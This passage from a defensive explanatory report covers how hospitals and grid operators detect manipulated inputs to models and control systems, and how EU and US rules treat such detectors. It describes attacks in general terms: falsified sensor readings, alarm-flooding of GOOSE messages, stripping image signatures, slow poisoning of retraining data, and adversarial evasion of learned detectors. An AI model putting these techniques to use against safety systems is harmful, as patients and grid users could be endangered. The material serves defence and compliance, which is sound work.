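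If the alarm is false, the hospital loses a few minutes of staff time and the model's output. The comparison in step 2 matters because a warning alone did little to help the radiologists in the *CT-GAN* study. But if the attacker controls the scanner's computer, both copies will show the same false image.

When a glucose reading is flagged, a finger-prick test with a separate meter takes about a minute and would provide better evidence than the patient review or repeat measurement that Elnawawy and colleagues suggest.

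While the patient waits for a finger-prick result, the right response to a flagged glucose reading depends on whether it has risen or fallen. If it jumps from 90 to 210 mg/dL, the app can withhold its suggested insulin dose until the result is in. A few minutes' delay in treating a genuine 210 usually does little harm, while unneeded insulin can be dangerous. If the reading drops to 50, the patient should generally take sugar at once, because an untreated low is more dangerous than a little extra sugar.

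A patient who is asleep can't do the test, so an automated pump could return to a preset background rate and alert a carer. This prevents a false reading from triggering a large dose, but a fixed rate cannot respond if glucose really is falling. The patient's doctor would have to set the limits in advance.

### When the attacker wants an alarm

An attacker who can't get false data past a detector can instead send data that it is sure to flag, either to make the system reject a working sensor or to annoy staff until they turn the detector off.

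In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of failure on a test system. Substation devices use short GOOSE messages to report faults and open circuit breakers, and each message carries numbers that should advance in a known order. The researchers sent about 1,000 false messages a second to a simulated protection device whose detector checked that order. The detector rejected the false messages at first, but then lost track of the sequence and began to discard genuine ones too. When the device checked each message's origin first, it discarded the false messages before they could disrupt the detector.

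Rate limits can also reduce the harm. A glucose sensor takes 288 readings a day, so if every flag required a finger-prick test, an attacker could force a patient to take 288 tests a day. A better design might stop using the sensor after three flags in an hour, notify the patient once and return to the usual testing schedule. A control centre could limit how many readings its software may remove from one area before an operator takes over. This limit would also hinder the attack that Kim and colleagues describe.

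These limits should apply only to notifications and automatic actions. The detector should still check and record every input, because otherwise an attacker could use up the day's quota with harmless false data and then send something dangerous.

A safe default is a way of working that remains acceptable even if an attacker keeps the system in it for hours. For example, radiologists could read scans without the model, and a grid could run on a previously checked generation plan with extra reserve. Holding the last accepted reading is riskier, because an attacker could wait for a convenient value and then provoke alarms to freeze it. If a system does hold old readings, they should expire quickly.

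### Authenticated grid messages

Without authentication, any device on the same part of a substation's network can copy or invent GOOSE messages, according to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026). IEC 62351, a family of security standards for power-system communications, recommends adding a message authentication code, or tag, to each message:

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\mathrm{IV},\,m)$$

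Here $m$ is the message, $k$ is a secret key that the sender and receiver share, and $\mathrm{IV}$ is a value that makes each calculation unique. The receiver recalculates the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ.

Herath and colleagues tested tags, sequence rules and the combination against four attacks.

| Attack | Tag only | Rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a genuine message | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
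| Forged message with plausible sequence numbers | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| Flood of false messages | Stopped | Genuine messages lost too | Stopped |
| Blocked messages | Missed | Detected but not stopped | Detected but not stopped |

A replayed message passes the tag check because its tag is genuine. IEC 62351 therefore also specifies checks on the sequence numbers.

Both checks together took 0.54 milliseconds on average and 0.88 at most, on a modest computer without special tuning. Herath and colleagues put the total delay, including the time to create the tag, below 2 milliseconds, within the 3-millisecond limit.

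Streams of measurements are harder to check in time. Substation instruments commonly send 4,000 or 4,800 messages a second, according to *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025), or about one every 0.2 milliseconds. The tag check alone averaged 0.38 milliseconds in the GOOSE test, so a device checking messages one at a time at that speed would fall behind. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) proposes a faster algorithm for these streams.

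### Signed medical images

DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, supports digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under DICOM (2024), a scanner may add a creator signature, which shows that the pixels have not changed since the scanner created the image. The authorisation signature in DICOM (2026) shows that the pixels are the same ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image.

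An attacker may be able to remove an image's signature. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, point out that this works wherever a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images. A hospital could prevent it by keeping a list of the scanners that sign their images and raising an alarm when an image from any of them arrives unsigned.

### Why a valid signature can accompany false data

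A valid tag or signature proves that someone with the key produced the data and that the data have not changed since, but not that the data were true. Malware on a scanner can alter an image before the scanner signs it. If an attacker perturbs the raw data of an MRI scan, the scanner will sign a reconstruction that contains false detail. Someone who heats a temperature sensor by hand can falsify its reading without touching the data.

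Shared keys are also weak because every device that can check a tag can create one, so an attacker who takes over one receiver could forge messages from the sender.

A power-engineering task force recommends basing trust on hardware. Its *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) describes batteries whose physical characteristics identify the device they power, and hardware that monitors how a device's built-in software runs. These methods make it harder to impersonate a device or change its software, but they would not reveal that someone is heating a sensor.

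### How widely is authentication used?

Eichelberg and colleagues found in 2020 that very few scanners could sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures that their other equipment could not use, so manufacturers had little reason to offer them. Imaging networks also lacked a widely accepted standard for renewing keys and certificates. One proposed solution for older scanners is a small computer that signs each image on its way to the archive, although it would also sign any image altered before reaching it.

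Signatures remain optional, and the template in DICOM (2026) that manufacturers use to describe their products lets them mark signatures as not applicable. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, would replace outdated algorithms, but hospitals would still need equipment that uses the new ones.

Many imaging servers lack even basic protection. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,979 DICOM services that anyone on the internet could connect to without logging in, and none used encryption. If a server also accepts new files, an outsider could add a false image. About half the services showed no sign of maintenance over five months. The researchers looked only at systems exposed to the internet, so these figures don't describe hospitals in general.

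Zografopoulos and colleagues say that the use of security extensions in the grid lags behind the installation of new equipment. None of these sources gives the number of substations that authenticate their messages or the number of hospitals that check image signatures.

### Placement, delay and records

A detector placed just before the model can't show where along the way an input changed. But if the scanner and the archive each record a cryptographic fingerprint of an image, a mismatch shows that the image changed between them.

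The detector can either hold each input until its check is finished or let the input through and raise an alarm afterwards. If a message has a 3-millisecond limit, the detector can hold it only if the check is very fast. Herath and colleagues say that machine-learning methods have not been shown to detect and stop attacks within that time. A learned detector is therefore better suited to checking a state estimator's inputs than a relay's commands.

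Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that detectors tested only in idealised simulations often fail when exposed to real protection equipment, noise and delays. They recommend tests that connect real devices to a simulated grid.

Investigators will need a record of the original input, its time and source, the score, the threshold, the detector's version and the response. It should also show who overrode an alarm and what they later found. A copy should go to a separate system that the monitored machines cannot edit, because intruders often erase their traces, as they did in Poland.

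Keeping more records does not always improve the evidence. Yaben and colleagues ran a decoy imaging server to attract attackers. Its raw logs overstated activity by up to 83% because the software recorded unrelated network traffic as imaging sessions.

### Updating a detector safely

New equipment can immediately make a detector's settings wrong. If the operator of the triangle adds a fourth meter, there are two spare measurements instead of one, and the chi-square threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 6.6 to 9.2. Keeping the old threshold would raise the false-alarm rate to 3.6%.

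When a hospital updates its detector because it has bought a scanner or begun to treat a new group of patients, it can run the old and new versions side by side before switching. It should also test both versions on a fixed set of altered and unaltered inputs to check that the update has not weakened detection. The hospital should keep the old version in case it has to switch back.

Retraining data need protection too. It may seem safest to discard everything the detector has flagged, but this gradually narrows what it treats as normal. Suppose each monthly update discards the inputs that the previous version flagged and sets a new threshold that flags 1% of the rest. If all the data are genuine and their distribution doesn't change, the false-alarm rate after $n$ updates is

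$$1-0.99^{\,n+1}$$

It rises from 1% to about 2% after one update and 12% after twelve.

Flagged inputs should return to the training data once independent evidence confirms them. For example, a glucose reading could return after a finger-prick test confirms it. A user's approval alone is weaker evidence.

Some manipulated data will never trigger an alarm. Waiting several weeks before training the detector on new data gives investigators time to discover an intrusion and exclude the affected period. Keeping a list of the data used to train each version also helps, as does comparing each update with a fixed, older detector. If the two increasingly disagree, normal conditions may have changed or an attacker may have been shifting the data slowly.

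### Results from field pilots

Several European projects have built security tools for utilities and hospitals, but public accounts describe demonstrations rather than measured performance. AI4CYBER planned to test its tools in energy, banking and hospital scenarios, according to *Fighting AI-powered cyberattacks with new AI technologies* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The project's CORDIS report for the period to August 2025, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity Reinforcement and System Resilience*, describes finished tools for detecting attacks, ranking alarms, automating responses and testing models against adversarial attacks. The report says the project met its technical objectives but gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or response times from the pilots.

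PHOENI2X, which ended in June 2025, aimed to validate its tools in energy, transport and health. According to the PHOENI2X website, its pilot partners included the Public Power Corporation, and the project held training workshops for the energy and health cases. We can't infer from the workshops how many attacks the tools would catch.

*White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector. The HEIR solution* (2023) reports that another project demonstrated its security framework with four healthcare providers. The framework covers general hospital security but does not screen inputs to medical models. COCOON is more relevant because it addresses manipulated measurements and false data injection in substations and local energy communities, according to Enlit, an energy-industry outlet.

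As of October 2026, no public results from a working utility or hospital appear to give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of a detector for manipulated model inputs. None appear to include a measurement of how often a fallback prevented or caused harm.

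## What do laws and standards require of grid operators, hospitals and suppliers?

No law in the EU or the United States appears to set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for manipulated inputs. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a detector. Most other rules require general security and let the operator or supplier decide whether that includes checking a model's inputs.

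### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

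This duty is binding and covers the detection of manipulated inputs. But "where appropriate" lets a supplier argue for a different defence, sometimes soundly. In the tests by Joel and colleagues, adversarial training protected the MRI model better than detection did. The duty's wording seems broad enough to include a scan altered to show a false tumour, although the terms that follow in brackets, "adversarial examples or model evasion", usually refer to perturbations.

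Suppliers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but it is unclear whether that includes a detector's error rates. Nolte et al. found shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which they wrote partly to help people drafting technical standards. Article 15 also lets suppliers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback like those described earlier could count towards compliance.

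In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment left Article 15 unchanged but repeated in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, a general security law for products with digital elements. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A supplier of grid software may therefore be able to rely largely on a general security assessment. Suppliers of medical devices can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes those devices.

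### Which medical and grid systems are high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Medical-device law is one of these laws. Software that supports diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment, so most commercial imaging models will be high-risk. The duties for these models start on 2 August 2028. The industry association MedTech Europe lobbied for a separate route through medical-device law, but its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not.

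Those duties could still be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements can be limited. Limiting the requirements on manipulated inputs would be hard to justify, because the medical-device rules contain only general security requirements.

Electricity systems are high-risk under a separate list in the Act, which includes safety components used to manage the electricity supply. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. Both dates still stood on 3 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they will not move automatically if the technical standards are late.

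The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would keep the electricity category narrow. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and that its user must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive. The same software at a smaller utility without that status would fall outside the category. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

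The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples, several of which resemble systems discussed earlier.

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Listed among the systems in scope, without a separate explanation |
| Anomaly detection whose results a person checks | No | It only adds to the information people have |
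| Monitoring of network traffic for intruders | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Warnings of likely outages, sent to the control centre | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Demand forecasting | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of imbalance for 15-minute intervals | No | There is no direct link to harm |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart, because supporting a decision normally means giving a person something to check. A detector that screens measurements before state estimation could fit either. If its alarms go only to security staff, the third row fits best. If it can remove readings from the estimate that operators use to keep the grid stable, the first row seems closer. Under the Omnibus, a system is also a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the supplier says it is meant for efficiency or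 convenience.

The AI Act probably does not cover conventional state estimators. Under the definition quoted in the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, whereas a conventional estimator applies a weighted least squares formula that an engineer wrote down. The Act could therefore regulate a learned detector but not the estimator it protects.

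Demand forecasts can be AI systems, but the draft would exempt them from Article 15. In the Swiss simulation described earlier, false temperatures led to frequent power cuts, but the simulated operator had few other safeguards. The result therefore doesn't prove the exemption wrong, though it does show how important those safeguards are. *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), voluntary guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers threats to demand forecasting and controls that utilities can use.

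Older systems get a further exemption. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, so a hospital could buy an imaging model in 2029 to which Article 15 does not apply. A significant design change ends the exemption. Adding a detector might count as such a change, which gives suppliers of older models a reason not to add one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

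### Other European duties

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage information-security risks in their software and protect it against unauthorised access. They must also monitor a device's performance after sale and report serious incidents. A manufacturer could decide that it needs a detector to meet these duties, but the regulation doesn't require one.

The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, also requires larger hospitals and electricity companies to manage security risks. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

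The electricity cybersecurity network code of 2024 adds duties for companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border power flows. It covers risk assessments, security controls, suppliers and sharing information about attacks, in some cases within four hours. Like NIS2, it is binding but concerns cybersecurity in general. A utility could meet both without testing whether its state estimator would detect a consistent set of false readings.

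### American rules for medical devices

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers applying to sell internet-capable devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a list of the device's software components, and evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security. These requirements cover an imaging model and a built-in detector as parts of one device, but they don't specifically require the manufacturer to detect manipulated inputs.

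The FDA's guidance is more detailed. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) describes a 2023 document that sets out expectations for threat modelling, software lists and the handling of vulnerabilities after sale. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to make a model err, among the threats a manufacturer should consider. Neither document is binding, but a reviewer can ask for the recommended evidence, and a manufacturer that leaves it out may wait longer for a decision.

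The HIPAA Security Rule requires American hospitals to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration. It also lists a mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data. A hospital must adopt the mechanism if it is reasonable, or document why it isn't and use a suitable alternative. Digital signatures or stored fingerprints of the data could satisfy this, so the rule does not require hospitals to run a learned detector. Hospitals can also follow IEC 80001-1, an international standard for managing the risks of networks that include medical devices.

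### American rules for the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series is one of the few sets of cybersecurity rules with binding financial penalties, according to *Cyber security of OT networks*.

The core of the series covers equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. This would normally include state estimation software in a large control centre, and any detector that can delete the software's inputs. It would probably not include a day-ahead demand forecast, because operators have hours to notice an error. Local distribution networks and household meters mostly fall outside the standards.

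Two of the standards come close to addressing manipulated inputs. One of them, CIP-012, requires utilities to protect real-time data sent between control centres from unauthorised modification. It doesn't cover the link from a substation to a control centre, where an attacker could replace meter readings.

CIP-015 concerns traffic inside a utility's own protected networks. Older standards concentrated on the boundary, so an intruder who had crossed it could move around with little monitoring. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's standards, approved this one in June 2025. Utilities must do the following:

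1. Collect data on connections, devices and communications inside the network.
2. Use at least one method to detect unusual activity in those data.
3. Evaluate what the method finds and decide whether to act.
4. Keep the relevant data and protect them from tampering.

On the schedule set at approval, the covered control centres must comply from October 2028 and other covered sites from October 2030.

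CIP-015 requires detection only of unusual network activity. It sets no detection rate, so a utility could probably comply with a tool like the traffic classifier that Hoque and colleagues tested and still miss most false readings.

TOP-010, a rule outside the cybersecurity series, may be more useful here. It requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, to show that quality to control-room staff, and to act on problems that affect their assessments of the grid. It does not distinguish between a faulty meter and a falsified one. A utility's procedure for meeting the rule would naturally include a residual test, and the utility could add the operating-state test described earlier. But a stealthy injection passes the ordinary quality checks, so the utility may have no sign of a problem to act on.

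### Official guidance on AI and attacks

In December 2025, CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with Australia's signals intelligence agency and partner agencies in several countries. This voluntary guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It recommends that people remain responsible for safety decisions and that operators have safe ways to keep working if an AI system fails. It also warns that false alarms from AI can add to the burden on staff. It sets no performance standard for detectors.

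The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses the limits of detection more directly. It calls attacks on a trained model's inputs "evasion" and cites Carlini and Wagner, who defeated ten detectors. It describes adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of an input, as the most resilient defences. All three make the model itself harder to fool, but each reduces accuracy or takes more computing time. The taxonomy is voluntary too, but a regulator or customer could fairly use it to question a supplier who claims near-perfect detection based on tests against ordinary attacks.

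### A hospital buys an imaging model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that looks for tumours on CT scans and has a built-in detector for manipulated inputs. The supplier sells the model and detector as one medical device, so its legal duties cover both. The EU column below assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the device.

| Task | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The manufacturer tests the device, and an outside assessor, called a notified body, reviews the evidence | The manufacturer tests the device, and the FDA reviews the evidence |
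| Document | The manufacturer writes the technical file and instructions, and the hospital keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The manufacturer submits security documents and a software list |
| Monitor | The manufacturer follows performance after sale, and trained hospital staff oversee use | The manufacturer watches for vulnerabilities, and the hospital assesses risks to its patient data |
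| Report | The manufacturer reports serious incidents to the authorities, and the hospital informs the manufacturer | The manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and the hospital also reports deaths and serious injuries |
| Approve changes | The notified body reviews significant changes | The FDA reviews significant changes, unless they follow a plan it has already authorised |

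None of these duties guarantees that the hospital will see the figures it needs. The hospital could use the contract to require those figures, including the false-alarm rate on its own scans and the results of adaptive attacks. The contract should also say who adjusts the detector's threshold when the hospital replaces a scanner. If the manufacturer bought the detector from another company, the Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement.

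A hospital that retrains the detector on its own scans can become the "provider" under the AI Act and take on the supplier's duties if the change is substantial. The original supplier would have to share its documentation and known failure modes, but the hospital would have to show that the altered system complied.

If the hospital instead buys a separate detector from a security company, the detector may not count as a medical device, because checking files for tampering is not a medical purpose. The imaging model would still have to meet Article 15, while general product-security law would cover the detector. Nobody would have a clear duty to test the two together, so the hospital would have to arrange that test.

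### A utility adds a detector to its control centre

Suppose a transmission utility installs a learned detector between its measurement database and its state estimator. The utility does more of the work itself than the hospital does, because no regulator approves grid software the way the FDA approves medical devices. The EU column again assumes that the detector is high-risk.

| Task | In the EU | In the United States |
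|---|---|---|
| Test | The supplier assesses its own system against the AI Act | The utility checks that the installation doesn't weaken its existing security controls |
| Document | The supplier writes the technical file, and the utility keeps logs | The utility records the installed software and keeps evidence for auditors |
| Monitor | The supplier follows performance, and qualified utility staff supervise use | The utility monitors its networks and the quality of its real-time data |
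| Report | The utility reports significant cyber incidents, and the supplier reports serious failures of the AI system | The utility reports a qualifying cyber incident within one hour of identifying it |
| Approve changes | The supplier repeats its assessment after a substantial change | The utility authorises changes to the recorded software |

If the European utility built the detector itself, it would also have the supplier's duties. If it bought one, the supplier might not know that the high-risk rules apply, because they depend on whether the utility is a critical entity. Under the draft guidelines, the utility need not reveal its status and can instead require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents, according to McCann FitzGerald.

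In the United States, the change-control standard, CIP-010, is better suited to ordinary software than to a detector. The standard requires a record of installed software, open network ports and security patches, so a new version of the detector would need authorisation but a new detection threshold might not. Raising the threshold could sharply reduce detection without changing any of the recorded items. A careful utility would treat a threshold change as a software change and repeat its detection tests, even if no auditor asked for the results.

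### What audits can establish

Sahin and colleagues studied how American electricity companies comply with the CIP standards. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, the study found that preparing evidence is a heavy burden for companies, that auditors often lack knowledge of operational technology, and that the audit process treats very different companies in the same way.

These findings concern audits in general, but they suggest how an audit of a detector might go. An auditor can confirm from documents that a utility has a method for finding unusual activity, that someone reviews its alarms and that the data are stored safely. To judge whether the method would catch a stealthy injection, the auditor would need to understand state estimation and know which attacks the utility had tested it against. A one-size-fits-all audit is unlikely to assess this.

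A utility could help an auditor by planting false readings in a copy of its data and reporting how many its detector flagged at the threshold in use. The CIP standards do not require this test, and staff who already spend a lot of time preparing evidence have little incentive to volunteer more.
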